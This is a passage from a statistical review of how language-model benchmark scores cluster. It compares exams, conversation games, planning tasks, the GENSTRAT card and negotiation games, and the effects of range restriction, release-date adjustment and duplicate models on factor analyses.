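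The 2025 abstract of *lmgame-Bench* described every game as a unique blend of capabilities, but the abstract of the 2026 conference version reports only that individual games align with core capabilities.

### Conversation games and cognitive tests

Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025), in *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*, compared a different kind of game with exams. They tested eight freely available models with between 7 and 72 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Falcon families. The exams were MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. The games came from clembench, a collection in which models reach a goal by talking to each other:

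- In Taboo, one player gets another to guess a word without using certain forbidden words.
- In the Reference Game, one player describes a grid so that the other can pick it out of three.
- In Private/Shared, a customer fills in a form with a service agent, and after each turn a third party asks the customer what the agent already knows.
- In two versions of the word-guessing game Wordle, the guesser gets either a clue or comments from a critic.

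The researchers also tried ordinary Wordle and an image game, but the models did too badly at them for a correlation analysis.

To find out which abilities the exams and games draw on, Momentè and colleagues gave the models a set of cognitive tests and computed Kendall's tau for each pairing. Leaving ties aside, tau is the number of model pairs that two tests put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Eight models make 28 pairs, so a tau of 0.86 means that 26 pairs are in the same order and two are in opposite orders. Tau is usually smaller than an ordinary correlation. For normally distributed scores, a tau of 0.5 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71.

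| Cognitive test | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard | Private/Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Understanding irony, hints and metaphor | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Rating the emotions of a character in a dialogue | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Inferring what a character knows | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Switching between tasks | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The two exams have nearly the same pattern of correlations, while Private/Shared correlates almost perfectly with the emotion test and only weakly with the reasoning tests. This is some evidence that a conversation game can measure something that exams don't, but it isn't clear what. Private/Shared is about what the other party knows, yet its correlation with the test of inferring what a character knows is no higher than the exams' correlations with it.

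Most of the other contrasts are weaker. With eight models and no ties, a tau is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level only if it is at least 0.64, which requires both measures to rank at least 23 of the 28 pairs of models the same way. Momentè and colleagues report that working memory correlates significantly with games but not with exams. Its tau is 0.62 with Private/Shared (with ties) and 0.50 with MMLU, a difference of about two pairs of models. Their full matrix contains 84 correlations, and about four would reach significance by chance if none of the measures were related.

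Momentè and colleagues also argue that games separate models better than exams do. For example, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B have similar exam scores but very different scores on Private/Shared, the image game and the two modified versions of Wordle. This compares only two models, and the gap could reflect noise or a failure to follow a game's format as well as a difference in skill. Game scores depend partly on how many games a model completes, so a model that breaks the rules can score badly even if it reasons well. A test of following instructions correlated with the games at 0.62 to 0.76, but also with MMLU at 0.64, so the format alone doesn't explain the difference.

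The published matrix gives the correlations of games and exams with cognitive tests, but not of the games with one another, so it doesn't show whether the games form a cluster. Taboo and the clue version of Wordle have the same correlations with several of the tests, which suggests that the models ranked in much the same order on both. But model size could explain this similarity, because the models range from 7 to 72 billion parameters and the larger ones in each family usually did better on both exams and games.

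### Planning tasks beside general benchmarks

One of the cognitive tests in that study was NATURAL PLAN, in which a model plans a trip between cities or finds a meeting time that suits everyone. Momentè and colleagues report that planning correlated more closely with exams than with games. Its tau was 0.18 with Private/Shared, 0.36 with Taboo, and 0.36 and 0.40 with the versions of Wordle, none of them significant. In this sample, planning and playing conversation games did not form a common strategic ability.

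The planning test was a poor one for these models. They had to answer without first writing out their reasoning, and they scored close to zero until the researchers added five worked examples to the prompt. The researchers also left out the hardest material to process, a set of meeting-planning problems with very long prompts. These planning scores may depend heavily on copying the answer format.

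No one appears to have published a factor analysis of language models that combines general benchmarks with the standard planning benchmarks. The planning benchmarks include Blocksworld, in which the model rearranges stacks by moving one block at a time, and PlanBench, which tests planning and reasoning about the effects of actions. The closest substitutes are BALROG, whose scores tracked the general component in Epoch AI's analysis, and Sokoban in *lmgame-Bench*. In *lmgame-Bench*, a small model trained on Sokoban also improved at some versions of Blocksworld.

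*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) studied planning alone. It fitted statistical models with different numbers of underlying abilities to results on the eight tasks of ACPBench Hard, a planning benchmark, and two abilities explained the results best. One is working through actions step by step, such as deciding which actions are possible in a situation, what an action would change and whether a plan works. The other is mapping out the problem, such as deciding which situations can ever arise and which conditions every successful plan must meet along the way.

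Larger models and longer reasoning did not improve all kinds of planning equally. A general factor that mostly reflects model size could therefore predict some planning tasks well and others badly. If planning has two parts, a battery with a single planning score would not separate them, and one with Sokoban as its only planning task might not measure one of them at all.

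## What strategic games share with one another and with a negotiation

The score tables described so far contain few strategic tasks, and most of those are for a single player. GENSTRAT, built by Shadarevian and colleagues, has fifty machine-generated card games. In their autumn 2026 revision, twelve models played 40,412 matches, and ten of those models also played six games of other kinds, including a negotiation. The table contains no exams, so it can show whether models that do well on one strategic task tend to do well on others. It is harder to tell whether the tasks share anything beyond general ability, because the study has only one outside score to check against.

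### Fifty card games and five properties

The researchers' program tried 12,351 random seeds and kept 2,000 playable games. It rejected games in which, for example, one seat won more than 65 per cent of decided matches under random play. The researchers then picked 50 of the 2,000, choosing games as different from one another as possible. These games yielded 20,206 pairs of seat-swapped matches.

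Overall strengths run from +0.72 chips a game for GPT-6 Astra to −2.56 for Llama 3.3 70B, with the other ten models between −0.55 and +0.64. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5.1 joined only in September and faced one to three opponents on each game, so their results on single games are noisy.

The researchers also measured five properties of each game by simulating play with simple programs instead of language models:

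- *State space* is the number of different situations a player can face, on a logarithmic scale.
- *Temporal contingency* is how far the comparison between the available actions depends on things the player can't yet know, such as later moves.
- *Opponent dependence* is how much the gap between two actions changes from one opponent to another.
- *Precision* is how many chips a player loses by choosing an action next to the best one.
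- *Information* is how much a search program loses if it ignores its own cards.

Temporal contingency matters most in what follows. At each decision, the simulation plays out every action under many possible futures. The results vary because some actions are better on average, because some futures are luckier whatever the player does, and because an action that is good in one future can be bad in another. Temporal contingency is the share of the total variance that comes from this last source, the interaction between action and future, averaged over decisions.

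A high value doesn't always mean that a game rewards planning. Shadarevian and colleagues give the example of a one-move game in which the player guesses a hidden coin toss, winning a chip if right and losing one if wrong. The average result is the same for both guesses and for both sides of the coin, so all the variance is interaction, and the game scores the maximum of 1 although there is nothing to plan. In the card games, too, some of the measure comes from cards the player can't see.

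### How far strength carries from game to game

Let α*ₘ* be a model's average strength and *d*ₘ𝑔 how much better or worse than that average it does on game *g*. If the *d*s are small, a model is about equally strong in every game. The researchers compared the variance of the two parts after subtracting the noise from playing a limited number of deals. That noise made up roughly half of the apparent variation between games.

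| | Variance of overall strength | Variance of game-specific departures | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve models | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.34 (0.20 to 0.54) |
| Without Llama 3.3 70B | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.65 (0.14 to 1.31) |

A ratio of *q* means that overall strength accounts for 1/(1 + *q*) of the true differences on a typical game. That is about 75 per cent with all twelve models and 61 per cent without Llama. If scores were spread about equally on each game, these would also be the average correlations between two games with the noise removed. The first component of a conventional principal component analysis, with games as the columns, would then explain about three quarters of the variance, or three fifths without Llama. Much of the apparent unity among the games therefore comes from one weak model, an example of range restriction. Overall strength is still the larger part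 without Llama, but the upper end of the second interval allows the game-specific part to be larger.

Predicting new results is a harder test than analyzing existing ones. Shadarevian and colleagues drew ten new games from the same generator, predicted each model's strength on them from its results on the original fifty, and fixed the predictions before any matches were played. The rank correlation between predicted and observed strength was 0.96 (interval 0.84 to 0.99). On ten other generated card games without betting, the rank correlation with the original leaderboard was 0.83 (0.65 to 0.95), so the models' skill evidently isn't confined to betting.

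### One pattern in the changes between games

A second analysis is a factor analysis of the 12 × 50 table of each model's strength on each game. The researchers standardised each model's row instead of each game's column, which removes overall strength and leaves the pattern of games on which a model does better or worse than usual. The factors summarise how these patterns resemble one another across models.

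The analysis detects patterns like the one in this invented example, where three models' strengths differ by the same proportions in every game, but the gaps are wider in harder games.

| Model | Easy game | Medium game | Hard game | After standardising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.4 | +0.8 | +1.2 | −1, 0, +1 |
| B | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.6 | −1, 0, +1 |
| C | −0.6 | −1.2 | −1.8 | +1, 0, −1 |

There is only one ability here, and the ranking never changes, yet the analysis finds a factor that explains all of the standardised variance, with A and B at one end and C at the other. This factor reflects differences in how strongly the games separate good players from bad ones. A single factor in this analysis is therefore not evidence of a second ability. Only several factors, or a ranking that reversed on some kinds of game, would suggest that the games draw on different skills.

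In the real data, one factor accounts for 38 per cent of the standardised variance. Shadarevian and colleagues tested it with a form of parallel analysis that uses the sampling noise in their own estimates, obtained by redrawing the matches many times, instead of random numbers. In tables containing only this noise, the largest factor exceeded 33 per cent one time in twenty. This threshold is much stricter than usual, since by the formula given earlier the largest factor in an ordinary random table of this shape would account for about 19 per cent. It is probably higher because one joint fit produces all the models' strengths on a game, which links their errors.

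They then tested for a second factor, taking the first as given, which avoids the shadowing problem described earlier. The second factor explained 16 per cent of the variance, and noise alone would produce a factor that large about one time in five. With the first factor removed, none of the 66 correlations between pairs of models was significant after correction for the number of tests. The researchers warn that fifty games give the test limited power, so it could have missed a weaker second pattern. The September models' noisy results make this more likely, because standardising gives every model the same weight however uncertain its scores are.

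The factor separates games much as the invented example does. Its scores on the fifty games correlate at 0.73 with temporal contingency and at 0.65 with state space. The best and worst models differ by 1.83 chips a game on the third of games with the least temporal contingency, and by 4.96 on the third with the most. Part of that increase comes from higher stakes. On the eight hardest games, the spread in chips is 1.69 times the spread over all fifty, but only 1.12 times on the strictest scale that corrects for the size of the swings.

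Some of the stretch may still come from planning. The researchers had another language model score the reasoning that players wrote before a move from 0 to 3 for thinking ahead. Each extra point was associated with 0.93 more chips in games high in temporal contingency than in other games (standard error 0.34). This doesn't show that planning caused the gain, since a player may write more about the future when the position makes the future matter.

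### Why the strengths sum to zero, and what follows

Matches measure only the difference in strength between two players, so adding five chips to every model's strength would leave all the predicted margins the same. To fix the scale, Shadarevian and colleagues require the models' strengths on each game to add up to zero. This would not affect a conventional analysis, with games as columns, because a correlation ignores each column's average, but it matters a good deal in an analysis of how models' patterns resemble one another.

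If *s*ₘ is the standard deviation of model *m*'s strengths across games and ℓₘ its loading on a factor, the constraint implies

$$\sum_m s_m\,\ell_m=0$$

for every factor. Some models must therefore have positive loadings and others negative ones. A factor on which all the models gain together is impossible, even if all of them really do play some kinds of game better. When one model gains on a game, the others must lose ground as a group.

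A single very weak model could even create a factor by itself. Suppose that eleven models are equally good and the twelfth loses to each of them by 1.2 chips on one game and by 6 chips on another. The eleven then have strengths of +0.1 on the first game and +0.5 on the second, while the twelfth has −1.1 and −5.5. The eleven's strengths rise only because the twelfth did worse, but standardising scales this small shared rise up to full size, and all eleven rows become identical.

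Llama is such a model, so it is important that the researchers repeated the analysis without it. The first factor still explained 39 per cent of the variance and exceeded the noise (*p* = 0.013), while the second still didn't. The first factor's scores on the games correlated at 0.93 or more between the versions with and without Llama. This rules out Llama as the only source, but the constraint still applies to the remaining eleven models.

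A strength of zero also looks the same whether all the models play a game perfectly or all play it badly. To tell these cases apart, the researchers computed an equilibrium strategy for 27 of the fifty games and had the models play against it. No opponent can beat such a strategy on average when both seats are played. The leading models broke even, and the three weakest lost almost a chip a deal. GPT-6 Astra chose an action that lost it nothing 99 per cent of the time. The strong models therefore play the easier games almost perfectly, so the differences between them there are mostly noise, and only the hard games still separate them.

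The card games also barely test adapting to an opponent, a supposedly strategic skill. When opponents came from the pool of simulated players, a player who knew the opponent's strategy could gain at most 0.05 standard deviations of the payoff by adapting to it in any of the fifty games. In matches against fixed programs, GPT-5.4 got 81 per cent of the way from the worst possible response to the best without seeing the opponent's program, and reached the best when the researchers showed it the program. The models can exploit an opponent they have been told about, but GENSTRAT's strength scores are weak evidence of how well they can work out an opponent's strategy for themselves, which a negotiator would often have to do.

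### Six games of other kinds

Shadarevian and colleagues built six further games outside the betting-game generator and fixed the main analysis before anyone played:

- Hidden Agenda is a card game in which players have secret objectives, steal and guard cards, and finally accuse each other.
- Market Salad is a card game of picking cards from a shared market, where one rank is poisonous.
- Declare Race is a card game of timing and bluffing, which ends when a player makes a declaration that the other may challenge.
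- The board game takes place on hexagonal spaces, with hidden areas, secret goals and face-down tiles.
- In the market, two sellers compete repeatedly without knowing when the competition will end, and changing a product costs money.
- In the negotiation, the players agree on a contract with four issues, each with private values, and can say whatever they like to each other.

The ten models played 36 pairs of matches in each game, except the market, which had 30, so each model played only about seven pairs per game. The table gives the ranks, with the fifty card games and LMArena re-ranked among the same ten models. LMArena is a public website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. The researchers used its text leaderboard as a measure of general capability.

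| Model | 50 card games | Hidden Agenda | Market Salad | Declare Race | Board game | Market | Negotiation | LMArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
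| Gemma 4 31B | 6 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 8 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 10 | 7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Rank correlation with the 50 card games | | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

All six games rank the models in much the same order as the card-game leaderboard. Averaging each model's strength over the six games raises the correlation with the leaderboard to 0.95, because the noise in single games partly cancels out.

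The negotiation correlates with the other five new games about as strongly as they correlate with one another. Calculated from the ranks, the average correlation is 0.70 between the negotiation and those five games, and 0.66 among the five. If negotiating were a separate ability, the first figure should be clearly lower than the second. But with only ten models, the test is weak. For example, the negotiation's correlation with the leaderboard is 0.82, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.4 to 0.96.

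The models' order in the negotiation also rests on small differences. The ten models' strengths range from −0.34 to +0.35 standard deviations of the payoff under random play, compared with −2.58 to +2.16 in the market. Six of the ten are between −0.08 and +0.04. The order of those six could easily change in a rerun, so the correlation depends mainly on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.4 at the top and on Llama and Qwen 3.5 at the bottom.

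The negotiation also scored a model only on its own payoff minus its counterpart's, averaged over both seats, so a model earned no credit for finding a deal that was better for both sides. The value that the two sides created together, beyond what they would have had without a deal, correlated with the leaderboard at only 0.54, and the interval for ten models includes zero. The agreement with the leaderboard therefore means that models that play cards well tend to take a larger share. With one exception, only the five weaker models accepted deals worth less to them than walking away.

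Claude Fable 5.1 has the most uneven profile in the table. It came first on the board game and third on both the market and the negotiation, but sixth to eighth on the three new card games. It also came second on the ten generated card games without betting and third on the ten fresh betting games, so its profile doesn't clearly divide between card games and richer environments. On the original fifty, its results varied between similar games no more than expected from noise.

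With about seven pairs of matches per game, much of the unevenness could be chance, but it still affects the correlations. The rank correlation between Hidden Agenda and the board game is 0.60, and Fable alone accounts for 49 of the 66 points of squared rank difference that keep it below 1.

### Predicting beyond a general-capability score

If all these games tracked general ability, a good general score should predict them as well as other games do. Among the ten models, LMArena correlates at 0.72 with the average strength over the six new games, and the card-game leaderboard at 0.95. To see what the card games add, Shadarevian and colleagues calculated a partial correlation, the correlation between two measures *x* and *y* that remains after a third, *z*, has been held constant:

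$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Here *x* is the card-game leaderboard, *y* is the strength on the new games and *z* is the LMArena score. The researchers fixed the test before they looked up any LMArena scores, when all ten models had completed three of the new games: Hidden Agenda, Market Salad and the board game. For those three games, the partial correlation was 0.98, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.76 to 1.00. When they later included all six games, it was 0.90, with an interval of 0.34 to 1.00. The six-game result is more relevant here because it includes the market and the negotiation, but the researchers hadn't planned that analysis.

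The negotiation by itself gives a lower value. From the ranks in the table, it correlates at 0.82 with the card games and at 0.49 with LMArena, which in turn correlates at 0.72 with the card games. The partial correlation is

$$\frac{0.82-0.49\times 0.72}{\sqrt{(1-0.49^2)(1-0.72^2)}}\approx 0.77$$

with an interval of very roughly 0.2 to 0.95. So a model that plays cards better than its LMArena score suggests also tends to bargain better than that score suggests. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.4 are the clearest cases. They are only fifth and fourth of the ten on LMArena but first and second in both the card games and the negotiation.

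The interpretation of these correlations depends on what LMArena measures. People vote on answers in conversation, and their votes may reflect helpfulness or tone as well as ability. Suppose there is no separate strategic ability, the card games measure general ability perfectly, the six new games correlate with it at 0.95, and LMArena correlates with it at 0.75. LMArena would then correlate with the new games at 0.95 × 0.75 = 0.71, and the partial correlation between the card games and the new games, controlling for LMArena, would be 0.90. The observed figures are 0.72 and 0.90, so a single general ability that LMArena measures imperfectly would produce nearly the same results.

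The problem shows up again in the six new games, which correlate on average at 0.68 with one another and at 0.58 with LMArena. A single factor reproduces both figures if each game loads 0.82 on it and LMArena loads 0.70. A general factor that LMArena measures perfectly, plus a strategic group factor, also reproduces them if each game loads 0.58 on the general factor and 0.59 on the strategic one. The data can't distinguish the two models because LMArena is the only test from outside the strategic set. If the table also included a handful of exams, as in the four-task example, the correlations between the exams would show how well each of them measured general ability.

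A low correlation with LMArena is even less informative without other strategic scores to compare. *Evaluating from Benign to Dynamic Adversarial* (2025) introduces Squid Game, a set of challenges modelled on the television series. The sum of a model's pass rates across all levels correlated at only 0.37 with Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena), and the paper suggests that "dynamic" and "static" abilities may be largely unrelated. However, the correlation is weak rather than zero, and noise in the pass rates could have lowered it.

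### Negotiation scores elsewhere

No one appears to have published another factor analysis of scores from negotiation or multiplayer games. The factorisation in *lmgame-Bench* covers mostly single-player games. The remaining evidence on negotiation comes from comparisons with exam scores and from studies showing how many different things can affect a negotiation score.

In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025), models with different personas negotiate the sale of an item. Models with higher scores on the exams MMLU, HumanEval, MATH and GPQA generally won more often and got better prices. Gemini 1.5 Flash did poorly on both the exams and the negotiation. The match was imperfect, and the paper recommends the game as a complement to the exams. How strongly these results support a separate ability depends mostly on the size of the mismatch, and without an estimate of the noise, one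 can't tell whether the mismatch is larger than chance would produce.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* and GENSTRAT both found that stronger models more reliably avoid deals that would leave them worse off, but they differ on whether skill goes into enlarging the total gain or dividing it. In the supply-chain simulation in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, more capable models realised more of the total gain, but a stronger buyer didn't necessarily take a larger share. In GENSTRAT, a model's share followed its strength closely, while the joint value followed it only loosely. The difference may depend on the scenario, since a contract with four issues gives a strong negotiator more ways to trade than a supply contract does.

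Even within one scenario, models can get the same score for different reasons. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) tested 13 negotiating agents, then gave them information they would normally have to infer, such as the type of counterpart they faced. Smaller models struggled to use it, while stronger models lost more of their gains in decisions made under uncertainty. For Claude Opus 4.6, *TERMS-Bench* attributed 53 per cent of the shortfall to uncertainty, 29 per cent to control of the negotiation and 18 per cent to inference. All 13 agents did worse when the counterpart's language contained useful hints than when it didn't. If a single ability explained these scores, its weakest part would have to differ between small and large models.

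Results from one negotiation scenario are also a poor guide to results in others. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026), an attempt to reproduce an earlier benchmark, found that the ranking of models changed inconsistently from one negotiation game to the next. Mistral-Small was competitive in two games but scored comparatively low in a third. The paper questions whether any one such game can serve as a benchmark of negotiation. GENSTRAT has the same weakness because it includes only one negotiation, and the agreement between its negotiation and card-game results would be more convincing if it held across several negotiations.

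Whether a factor analysis places negotiation near the card games or far from them could also depend on which measure of negotiation it includes. *PieArena* reports several, including the average share of the gain and the proportion of negotiations that end in a deal. Across ten of its models in negotiations over several issues, the rank correlation between these two measures is only 0.08. Claude Opus 4.5 took the largest average share, 59 per cent, while GPT-5.2 closed the most deals but ranked eighth by average share. The deal rates all lie between 91 and 98 per cent, so their order is partly noise.

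## How the choice of models changes the factors

Scores on GENSTRAT's card games shared less variance without the weakest model, and the same can happen in any score table. Correlations depend on how much the models differ, so two analysts who run the same benchmarks on different models can get general factors of very different sizes.

### Range restriction

Suppose that a model's score on each of two tests is its general capability plus noise, and that the noise has a variance of 1 and is independent from test to test. If general capability has variance *V*, each test has variance *V* + 1. The two tests share only the general part, so their covariance is *V* and their correlation is

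$$r=\frac{V}{V+1}$$

In a sample that runs from small old models to the frontier, *V* might be 9, which gives a correlation of 0.9. Among the current leaders it might be 1, which gives 0.5, even though the tests and the noise are the same. Statisticians call this effect *range restriction*. With ten such tests, the first principal component would account for 91 per cent of the variance in the wide sample and 55 per cent in the narrow one.

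One test predicts the other about as accurately in both samples, with a typical error of 1.4 points in the wide sample and 1.2 in the narrow one. The correlation is higher in the wide sample because the models there differ more. Someone who wants to know which of today's leading models will bargain best is comparing a narrow sample, where an exam score accounts for 25 per cent of the variation, compared with 81 per cent in the wide sample.

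We can add a strategic cluster to this example by using two exams and two strategic tasks. Half of the variance of 1 then comes from a skill that the two tasks in each pair share, and the other half remains independent noise.

| | Wide sample (*V* = 9) | Narrow sample (*V* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation within pairs | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Correlation across pairs | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| First component | 94% | 69% |
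| Contrast between exams and strategic tasks | 4% | 19% |
| Each remaining component | 1% | 6% |

Among models of equal general capability, the two strategic tasks correlate at 0.5 in both samples. In each sample, the contrast is three times as large as each remaining component (before rounding). An analyst who stopped at the first component would see almost nothing but general ability in the wide sample. Comparing the contrast with the variance left after the first component, as Dobriban and Owen recommend, shows the same cluster in both samples.

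Narrow samples are usually small, and with eight models the confidence interval around a correlation of 0.7 reaches zero. Choosing the top models by their average score on the same benchmarks also distorts the correlations. If all the models tied on that average, the effect would be the same as subtracting the first component, which made exam and strategic scores correlate at −0.6 in the four-task example. The top ten models on a leaderboard don't tie exactly, so the effect is weaker, but it still makes strategic skill look more separate than it is.

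### Benchmarks that cover different years

Epoch AI has published rank correlations between the benchmarks it tracks, keeping only benchmarks for which every pair had at least five models in common. Its description of the analysis and its newsletter both give 15 benchmarks, but its summary of the results gives 17. Epoch AI sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. One sentence of the analysis mistakenly swaps the last two figures, but the order given here matches the newsletter.

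Dividing 0.68 by 0.79 gives 0.86, a rough estimate of how closely the abilities behind two categories are related. Spearman got the same figure for Latin and French. The comparison is loose, partly because the "other" category does not really measure a single ability and some correlations may be based on only five models. With five models, a correlation of 0.73 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.98.

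The formula for range restriction gives a rough idea of how these correlations would change with a different sample of models. If we treat the medians as ordinary correlations, general capability has a variance of about 2.1 and the category skills 0.34, in units where the variance from everything except general capability adds up to 1. Halving the standard deviation of general capability among the models would lower the correlation across categories from 0.68 to 0.35, and within categories from 0.79 to 0.57. The gap between the two would double, and the categories would look much more like separate abilities.

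Epoch AI warns that the range of models matters. Its scores for METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart rank in the same order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench, which tests the understanding of long stories, covers only models released since December 2024. Models released that close together can rank differently on different benchmarks.

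Differences in coverage can create a cluster by themselves. For example, four tests might all measure only general capability. Two are card games that researchers have run on both old and new models. The other two are exams, and any pair that includes an exam shares only new models. By the earlier formula, the card games might correlate at 0.9 and every other pair at 0.5. A factor analysis would then suggest that the card games have something special in common, even though all that sets them apart is the longer list of models they share. In practice, the exams are more likely to form the spurious cluster, because strategic benchmarks are newer than most exams. The strategic tasks would then seem loosely related to everything.

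Analysts can avoid this by using the same models for every correlation, as Zhu did, at the cost of discarding most of the table.

### Adjusting for release date and size

Another approach is to keep the wide sample and remove the part of each score that a model's release date predicts. The size of that part differs greatly between benchmarks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) let models use large amounts of computation per task and correlated their success with release date. Kendall's tau was 0.944 for hacking challenges, 0.867 for both TerminalBench and FrontierMath, 0.414 for the software tasks of SWE-Bench Pro and 0.067 for HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. The samples were probably tiny, since six models give a tau of 0.867 when the newer model scores higher in 14 of the 15 pairs, and 0.067 when it does in 8. If the difference is real, a benchmark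 like HealthBench would correlate less with the others than they do with each other in any sample that spans several years, and adjusting for release date would narrow that gap.

In Krakauer's results for five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent after such an adjustment. In a slightly larger sample of 22 models, with the same benchmarks except graduate-level science, it fell similarly, from 93 to 81 per cent. All six correlations between the four benchmarks stayed positive, with an average of 0.75.

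Krakauer controls for date more roughly, by comparing models released before and after the end of March 2024. The average correlation between the four benchmarks fell from 0.90 for the earlier models to 0.73 for the later ones. Krakauer attributes the drop to developers specialising, since models released within a few months of each other have almost no time trend to inflate their correlations.

Range restriction could also explain the drop, because models released in the same month can differ widely in ability. The earlier period included both GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest model in Krakauer's main sample. By the formula above, correlations of 0.90 and 0.73 correspond to variances of 9 and 2.7, so a 45 per cent fall in the standard deviation of general ability would account for the whole drop. Average scores on the five benchmarks also rose from 59 to 80 per cent between the two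 periods, which left the models less room to differ. When Krakauer instead added models one by one to a growing sample, the first component always explained more than 90 per cent of the variance, which is expected if the old, weak models kept the range wide.

Zhu fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and repeated the factor analysis on what was left. The first of three factors' share of the common variance fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for this drop of 14.9 points runs from −5.3 to 32.7, so the data are compatible with no drop. When Zhu kept one row for each underlying model, the first factor's share started at 90.2 per cent and fell by 24.1 points. On 58 models with known training compute, adjusting for date alone lowered the share by 16.5 points, and adjusting for both date and compute lowered it by 9.3.

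These figures are unstable partly because of how Zhu measured the first factor. In the unadjusted table, the squared loadings of the three factors sum to 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32. But the second eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is only 0.91, and no dimension after the first can account for much more than that. The second factor must therefore contain part of the general dimension. Rotating the factors so that the first captured as much variance as possible would raise its share of the common variance from 74.5 per cent to at least 83 per cent.

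The jump to 90.2 per cent supports this reading, since Zhu's smaller table differs from the larger one by only seven of 96 rows, too few to transform the structure of ability. The 14.9 points therefore can't be used to measure how much of the general factor is due to date. Parallel analysis gave a steadier result, keeping one factor both before and after the adjustment.

Zhu had set a threshold of 15 points in advance, based on a misreading of Kearns that Zhu later recognised. Zhu had attributed the drop in the dominant factor's share to Kearns's control for model size, but the logit transformation caused it. After the transformation, the three largest factors had shares of 41, 37 and 14 per cent without a term for size, and 41, 36 and 14 per cent with one. Kearns's better evidence on size comes from subtracting the score that a model's parameter count predicts on each of the 19 tasks. This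 lowered the average rank correlation from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first eigenvalue from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62 to 49 per cent of the total variance. Parallel analysis then supported six factors instead of five, so removing size made slightly more structure visible.

In all three studies, the general factor shrank but did not disappear. The adjustments are incomplete, though, because a straight line removes only steady progress. If a new training method suddenly improved both planning and mathematics in late 2024, models trained with it would score above the line on both. The adjusted planning and mathematics scores would then cluster together because of the new method.

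### Copies, families and outliers

Samples often contain groups of models with something in common besides ability, such as a developer, a training method or an ancestor. Suppose that two tests are unrelated within each group and have a variance of 1 there, but that a fraction *f* of the models scores *d* points higher on both. Across the whole sample the two tests correlate at

$$r=\frac{f(1-f)d^2}{1+f(1-f)d^2}$$

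With half the models in the group and a gap of 2, the correlation is 0.5. A gap that appears on every test adds to the general factor, while one that appears only on games and negotiations creates a strategic cluster. If every model in the sample belongs to the group, the gap doesn't affect the correlations.

Anyone can download an open model, adjust it slightly and publish it under a new name, so a set of models may include many near copies of one model. Copies of an average model have little effect on correlations because they shrink the variances and covariances alike, but copies of an unusual model can create a correlation. For example, if 50 models have unrelated card-game and negotiation scores, adding 50 copies of one model that is 2 standard deviations above the average on both would produce a correlation of 0.67.

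Ilić and Gignac removed copies from their 3,862 models in three ways. A clustering algorithm removed near duplicates, leaving 2,680. Three months later, 264 of these had disappeared from the repository, and one more was a duplicate whose name differed only in capitalization, which left 2,415. From these, Ilić and Gignac made a second sample of 1,599 by judging names and parameter counts themselves. They made the third, of 591, with a rule that treated two models as copies if they had the same number of parameters and their names were at most 20 single-character edits apart.

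The last rule can remove unrelated models, because any two names of up to 20 characters are within 20 edits of each other. It also misses a copy with a long new name. But Ilić and Gignac report highly similar results for all three samples, which is good evidence that copies didn't produce their general factor. Copies can still distort parallel analysis, which treats every row as an independent model and so sets a lower threshold when there are more rows. For 12 tests, the rough formula given earlier puts the threshold for the first factor at 1.31 with 591 models and 1.15 with 2,415.

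**Base and instruction-tuned models.** A base model has learned only to continue text, and developers then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed 77 base models and left out instruction-tuned ones to avoid the effects of this further training. The first component explained nearly 80 per cent of the variance, and the first three explained about 97 per cent. A separate analysis of instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, gave a similar pattern.

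*Safetywashing* (2024) also found strong correlations between benchmarks in both base and chat models, but the benchmarks that went together differed noticeably between the two. Neither result covers samples that mix them. A base model can do well on multiple-choice exams but may never reply to an offer or make a legal move in a card game. A mixed sample would therefore give games and negotiations a common factor that reflects only whether a model can take part in a conversation. A few models can be enough to create a factor. For example, three InstructGPT models largely defined two of Burnell and colleagues' factors.

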